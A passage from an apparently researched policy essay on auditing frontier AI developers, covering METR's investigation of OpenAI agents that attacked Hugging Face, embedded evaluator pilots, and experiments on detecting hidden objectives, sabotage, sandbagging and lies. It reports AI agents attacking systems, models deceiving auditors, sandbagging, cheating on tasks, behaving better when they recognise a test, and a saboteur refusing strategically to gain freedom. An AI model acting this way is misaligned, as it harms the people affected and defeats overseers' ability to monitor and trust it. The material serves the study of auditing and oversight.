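Much of this depended on OpenAI inviting the investigators back. It had planned a single two-day visit, and for the first two visits it provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected itself. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that it had picked with a simple search. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

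To check the larger collection, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor limited to one visit and the company's first selection of data could not have run this check, so a mandate should let auditors request more data after writing a first draft.

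### What the investigators could not establish

The agreed scope left out some of the most important questions. The investigators did not examine similar behaviour during training, which had begun by May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. They could not say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their findings therefore explain much of what happened in one week of July but give little assurance that it won't happen again.

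OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. A reader who saw both could easily assume that one confirmed the other.

The amount of evidence was another problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). Two million tokens, very roughly 1.5 million words, would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, even though copies of that model made up about 5% of the attacking agents.

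The AI readers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One of them missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Rules about auditors' shareholdings and job histories do not address this kind of conflict of interest. Using a rival's model could expose OpenAI's confidential records to that rival. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines would avoid both problems, but it might be worse at the work.

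METR took no payment for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, roughly the expected cost of an entire audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level. An evaluator that refuses fees may therefore still depend on the company it evaluates for computing power. OpenAI also had to raise usage limits and switch off some of the model's cybersecurity filters before the analysis could run at full speed.

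OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR said that, apart from the redactions it had flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

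The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents like this one systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes a separate three-week exercise in which outside researchers found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI then acted on the findings.

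### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Before the attack, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with a four-week assessment window. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage that Gyges quotes. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training.

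Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank supervisors work for the state and the bank can't dismiss them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. The team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, which gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

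The arrangement builds on METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, one of which shows what outsiders can learn from private documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

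METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could equally have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.97. Testing the model from outside would not have revealed the difference.

### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-level access in September. Two months later, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. The table compares these agreements with the one at Anthropic.

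| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's models and safety practices, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and what employees say needs confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
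| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The pilots fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called them much more restrictive, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

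Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, a large number of past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

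Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so people outside management will see them, though these people still belong to OpenAI's governing bodies.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a larger gap. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on a released model but miss half the deception in a more capable internal one. Transluce could publish only the first result, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

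Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine human control, that demanding tests do not provoke models to attempt this, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These claims are closer to an auditor's criterion than anything in the other pilots.

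Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the AI safety pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive result would be useful for the public to know about, but only if readers don't take it to mean that Apollo found no problem.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. Its findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be too generous to count the work as an independent audit under the law.

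OpenAI can also quietly drop an evaluator it dislikes by letting a pilot finish and declining to arrange another. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. METR's role at Anthropic is more open-ended, but it also depends on the company's continued permission.

### The fight over what evaluators can publish

Two days before Anthropic announced the METR agreement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

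The companies were worried that evaluators who had worked inside one company could take its trade secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Employees might be reluctant to tell evaluators anything awkward while colleagues watched, and the ban would limit METR's ability to compare several developers, which is part of what makes it useful.

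Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarised the companies' replies. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as protecting confidential information. The evaluators have mostly accepted redactions but insisted on being able to tell readers about them. Apollo Research says its right to explain the limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. Its terms with OpenAI also rule out redacting something merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

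Those rights help but don't remove the underlying conflict. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. METR, for example, could freely share the main conclusions of its November assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

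The British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked for the full version. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White (2026) called it a serious finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI for research accounted for most of the acceleration. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off.

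The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing the material but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a private copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's concern that rivals could use the evidence to speed up is partly about safety, since its chief executive has called on the industry to slow down. But that concern justifies limiting how many people read the evidence, not withholding it from every public authority. A mandate could require the evaluator to send the full report to a regulator with secure facilities, whereas the Illinois Act gives the state only the redacted report.

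### The dismissed researchers and the evaluators' sources

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

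The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of doing so. In a letter, the three said they feared how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important about safety, especially if the rule does not specify what evaluators may be told. Whatever happened in this case, other employees now have reason to be careful. A mandatory audit would work better if the law explicitly allowed staff to answer the auditor's questions and protected them when they do.

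OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also limits what the public can learn from employees. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a mistaken rumour, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account for which an employee is the only source.

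### Close enough to learn, and perhaps too close to judge

The AI Assurance Levels describe audits of whole companies, so none of these arrangements fits the scale well. The Hugging Face investigators saw incident records of the kind expected at AAL-2, but they had only six days and examined only one incident. Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1, even though Transluce can read internal documents. Apollo and METR have some AAL-2 access at OpenAI, including versions of models saved during training, but only to answer narrow questions. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 overall. None of the arrangements reaches AAL-3, the level at which an auditor could realistically catch a company that set out to deceive it. The Hugging Face investigators noticed no sign that transcripts had been redacted, but they relied partly on OpenAI's word that none had been.

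Within those limits, the evaluators learned things that outsiders could not have. Someone testing OpenAI's public models would not have discovered how 1,200 internal agents worked together, and nobody without internal access at Anthropic could have known that "not yet by a factor of 2" might mean 1.97. These cases are good evidence that internal records help evaluators, though they don't show how much each kind of access contributed.

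The evaluators themselves have also provided some direct evidence of dependence. The Hugging Face investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. METR also said that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. Few auditors are so candid, which gives readers more reason to trust METR, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without these concerns.

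Anthropic says evaluators need, among other things, to be independent, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious financial pressure but not the wish to be invited back.

Keeping evaluators outside would make them more independent but leave them with much less to report. It would be better to keep them inside and take away the company's power over whether they stay. A regulator could also borrow the repeat checks from Gujarat by having a second team examine a sample of the same records. That team should have no prospect of further work at the company, which would have to preserve the unredacted evidence and let the team see it. In the Hugging Face case, the second team would also need a way to study the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted before the first team arrived.

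## Experiments on finding what a model or developer hides

Nobody knows how much the evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic missed, because nobody has a complete list of what there was to find. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden property and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. If auditors with good access often miss a planted property, a law that grants the same access won't make their audits reliable.

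### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

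An auditor can look for a hidden objective directly by searching the training data for whatever taught it to the model. Other methods rely on the chance that a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant won't keep it in another role. An auditor can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or remove the chat format and have it continue a piece of raw text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues used both methods. An ordinary chat window allows neither, so an auditor given "query access" may or may not be able to use them.

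The experiment is good evidence that access can matter, but it doesn't show which kind, because all three successful teams had both the weights and the training data. The fourth team may also have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky.

### Results from later tests

AI agents have since repeated the audit. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective 13% of the time. It tended to get stuck on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

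Pooling has a limit if the agents share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling in which *n* auditors whose misses have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent auditors, and adding more agents can never raise that number above two.

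Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a much larger set of 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and had been further trained not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which had another AI write varied texts for the model to continue.

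Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse than that, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. This seems to conflict with the 2025 result, but none of the investigator's tools let it search the training data. The investigator also made poor use of some tools that had turned up relevant evidence. A more skilled one might have done better with the same access.

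The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared when the model had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these cases a naturally occurring hidden objective would resemble, so a regulator can't treat 58% as the chance that a real audit would catch one.

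Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models with the same planted quirk about baking cakes. Both showed it about 71% of the time, but one was damaged and repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A tool that translates internal activity into words found more signs of the quirk in the undamaged model. Across 19 such models, the tool tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Tests on damaged models may therefore understate how well this tool works. Narrow training can also leave obvious traces inside a model, which makes other tools look better than they are.

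### Saboteurs and models that underperform

Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three versions of Claude that it had trained to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and on two harmless versions. An Anthropic researcher working with an auditing agent identified all five correctly within two hours, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these didn't show up once it averaged over thousands of transcripts. An auditor who receives only a summary of test results could miss what the individual transcripts show.

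This was a fairly easy test, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder one. One team trained some models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. This imitates "sandbagging", in which a model conceals its real ability. A second team tried to tell these models from harmless ones, and misclassified most of the models even after it was allowed to train them. Sandbagging models that had learned to copy a weaker model's answers were particularly hard to detect from their behaviour alone.

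Training each sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. For a safety audit, though, knowing what a model can do may be enough, whether or not it was hiding the ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than ones that underperform for reasons of their own.

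### How much access an auditor needs

Giving auditors more access exposes trade secrets, so it is useful to know when less would be enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three resources at once: how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how much computing power it used. A small neural network called a probe served as the auditor, and its number of parameters (adjustable values) was the proxy for computing power.

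| Task | Models audited | Data for the auditor | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Spot substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

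A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model gives men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.45, the gap is 0.15. Larger probes reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

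In the second task, the developer is dishonest. Suppose an auditor asks how a lending model would treat an applicant, and the model would refuse them. The developer instead reports the model's answer for a similar applicant, whom the model would approve with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a substituted answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

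When the probe saw only the final decision, it scored about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the model's raw score for each decision raised the probe's average by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still carries information about which applicant the model was really assessing. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so the probe would still put nearly a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

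Goyal and colleagues call two resources "fungible" if an auditor can get equally good results with less of one and more of the other. A developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals might then offer extra queries instead. No number of queries would compensate an auditor who saw only the lending model's final decisions. For detecting lies, extra transcripts nearly made up for the lack of internal access. The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. On Mistral, extra transcripts could fully make up for the missing layers.

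These exchange rates are rough. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each, and the trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination. A real auditor wouldn't know the right answers, so it couldn't pick out the best run. Better methods might also get more out of the same resources.

### Training a lie detector

The probes for the third task look for signs of lying in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To train a probe, researchers need replies that they know to be honest or dishonest. Goyal and colleagues used about 450 statements for each model. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right.

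They then ran each reply through the model again and averaged the activations over the reply. They trained the probe on these averages to separate lies from honest replies, and tested it on statements it had not seen. With one internal layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average score was 0.98. The layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit of internal access, adding 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

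A probe of this kind tests only whether a model is honest, so it can't be expected to flag a false statement that the model has learned as true, such as that a dangerous drug dose is safe.

The probes may also be partly detecting the instruction to deceive, which real users rarely give, rather than the lie itself. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried the same probes on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user seems to have harmful intentions. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies where a model under pressure changed its usual answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

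More access sometimes made this worse. On that last kind of lie, scores were highest when the probe had the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and fell modestly as it was also given the model's internal layers. More training transcripts also tended to lower scores on unfamiliar lies, probably because a probe with more detail learns the peculiarities of the lies it was trained on. An auditor with complete access could therefore be more confident in its lie detector and still miss important lies.

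False alarms are a problem too. In the sandbagging experiment, a harmless habit of overusing double negatives set off the lie probes. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and a model lies once in every 1,000 replies. In 100,000 replies, the probe would catch 90 lies and flag 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. It could help an auditor choose which replies to investigate, but an alarm alone would be poor evidence that a reply was a lie.

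### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves differently, the auditor's results don't show how it behaves in use, which is what the public wants to know. Adding more test questions doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

In a simulated emergency, an employee demanded that one of Anthropic's saboteur models release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur reasoned that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for real sabotage later, then refused. Someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour, but the auditor could also read the reasoning.

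Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to underperform without being caught, the company's monitors could miss the underperformance. OpenAI also warns that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits the alignment results, and that finding no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

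Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models, as well as in what they write. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores whether awareness of the test affected something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that 43% of transcripts reached the scoring threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with about a third for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit's results.

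One outside test suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and compared the models on one task, but it shows how an auditor could measure the effect.

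### What a law would have to guarantee

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. The experiments give a rough idea of what such rules might contain.

| Claim | What the law would have to guarantee | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The system treats two groups alike | Plenty of queries of the auditor's choosing, and enough computing power to analyse them | Groups that the auditor did not compare |
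| The developer reported the model's real answers | Raw scores and activations, including the layer nearest the input | Whether the developer faked the activations too |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Permission to train the model on correct answers | Abilities that this training doesn't bring out |
| The model doesn't tell a particular kind of lie | Activations from at least the layer nearest the output, and labelled examples of that lie | Other kinds of lie |
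| The model has no hidden objective | Weights, training data, full transcripts with the model's reasoning, and prompts outside the chat format | Whether the auditor missed one |

A general phrase such as Illinois's "all materials reasonably necessary" would let a company justifiably say that a fairness audit doesn't need the model's weights. But withholding the weights would severely limit a search for a hidden objective.

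Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that full access to a model's internals is not enough if the developer could have altered what the auditor sees. They recommend grading evidence by who could have changed it undetected. A log that the company controls would rank below one whose digital fingerprint is held by an outside witness, and records produced on hardware that can prove which software it ran would rank highest. Because genuine records can still be incomplete, Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each record to state what it leaves out.

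No level of access in these experiments could establish that a model has no hidden objective, never lies, or will behave in use as it does in tests. If an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit would detect one 58% of the time with no false alarms, a clean result would lower that chance to about 4.5%. This is useful but far from a guarantee, and 58% is probably too optimistic for a model that hides its objective well.

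Regulators could at least measure how well each auditor performs. They could occasionally add two test models to those an auditor examines, one with a planted behaviour and one harmless, and publish how often the auditor finds the planted behaviour and how often it wrongly flags the harmless model. Auditors must not be able to tell the test models from real ones, which is difficult to ensure when narrow training leaves such obvious damage.

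## Systems that change after they are audited

Even a flawless audit describes a system only as it was during the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the AI Assurance Levels, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers can update AI systems far more often than companies change products in other regulated industries.

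### What changes, and what an outsider can notice

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that a company's tax assistant gives a false answer to fewer than 1 in 100 customer questions. Changes made after the audit could make that finding wrong.

| What changes | Example | What an outsider can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company retrains the model on recent conversations | Different answers, if somebody kept the old ones |
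| Instructions | The company tells the assistant to be brief | Shorter answers, but not the reason for them |
| Tools | The assistant searches a different tax database | Different links, if the assistant shows its sources |
| Safeguards | The company loosens a filter on tax evasion | Nothing, unless somebody sends requests that the filter used to block |
| Settings | The company shortens the model's reasoning to save money | Perhaps faster replies |
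| Use | Customers start asking about foreign inheritances | Almost nothing, because the conversations are private |

The law can change too, so an assistant that nobody has touched may start giving false answers in a new tax year.

A model's name is a poor guide to whether it has changed, because a company can put a new version behind an old name. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. (Jerry Kaplan teaches at Stanford and is not the Jared Kaplan who works at Anthropic.)

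### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the two models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Both models are long obsolete, but the dispute over these figures shows how easily a comparison of two versions can mislead.

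Fewer programs worked in June because that version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic checker could not run the result. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but the new formatting would still have broken a customer's software that expected only code.

The result on prime numbers was also less clear than it looked, because the test in the first version of the paper used only primes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of the model almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but nobody had shown a loss of ability.

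Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could apparently identify these as composite.

The study also found changes that an average score would not show. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 87% to 82%, but 12% of its answers changed. GPT-4 also improved by answering fewer sensitive questions, so by June an audit from March would have overstated this danger. It answered 21 of 100 such questions in March and 5 in June. With a popular trick for getting round its safeguards, the number fell from 78 to 31.

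### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its model GPT-4o in about a year. The update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no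 test for flattery, and OpenAI released the update.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

A compliance auditor might well have approved this release, because OpenAI had run its tests and the results were good. A yearly audit of the model would probably have missed the episode. The update was in full use for about four days, so an unannounced test on a random day of the year would have had roughly a 1% chance of catching it. Rerunning an earlier audit's tests after the update would have helped only if one of them measured flattery.

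### The Llama 4 that Meta ranked and the one it released

Also in April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Maverick ranked second, but Meta had entered a version it had customised to appeal to human voters. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The 30-place drop may overstate the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often have very similar scores.

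In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, partly disclosed it by crediting the score to "an experimental chat version", but a reader could still easily have assumed that the score belonged to the model available for download.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before the launch. Developers with this privilege could publish their best result and withdraw the others, and nobody guaranteed that the ranked version matched the public one. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.)

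Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if the versions are identical. If random error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the version before seeing any scores, but must then make sure customers get that version.

### Comparing the answers

The simplest way to check is to ask the live service and a saved copy of the audited system the same questions. Suppose an auditor asks each of them four times whether an expense is deductible, and the saved tax assistant answers yes every time while the live service answers no every time.

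There are 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two groups of four, and only two put all the yeses in one group. If the systems were identical, this split would happen by chance 2/70, or 2.9%, of the time. An auditor who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% would conclude that the systems differ. If one answer in each group had gone the other way, 34 of the 70 divisions would be at least as uneven, so the result would have a 49% chance of happening with identical systems and would be no evidence of a switch.

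Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply similar reasoning to longer answers. Their test compares two sources by measuring whether answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it typically detected a compressed or watermarked copy of a model 77% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

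A difference doesn't prove that a service is worse or its owner dishonest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that running the same model on different software can also make the test detect a difference. Jerry Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from one unchanged model to see how much difference noise alone produces.

False alarms also accumulate. An auditor who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system never changes. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test cuts the yearly chance to about 5%, but the auditor then needs more answers each week to detect a real change.

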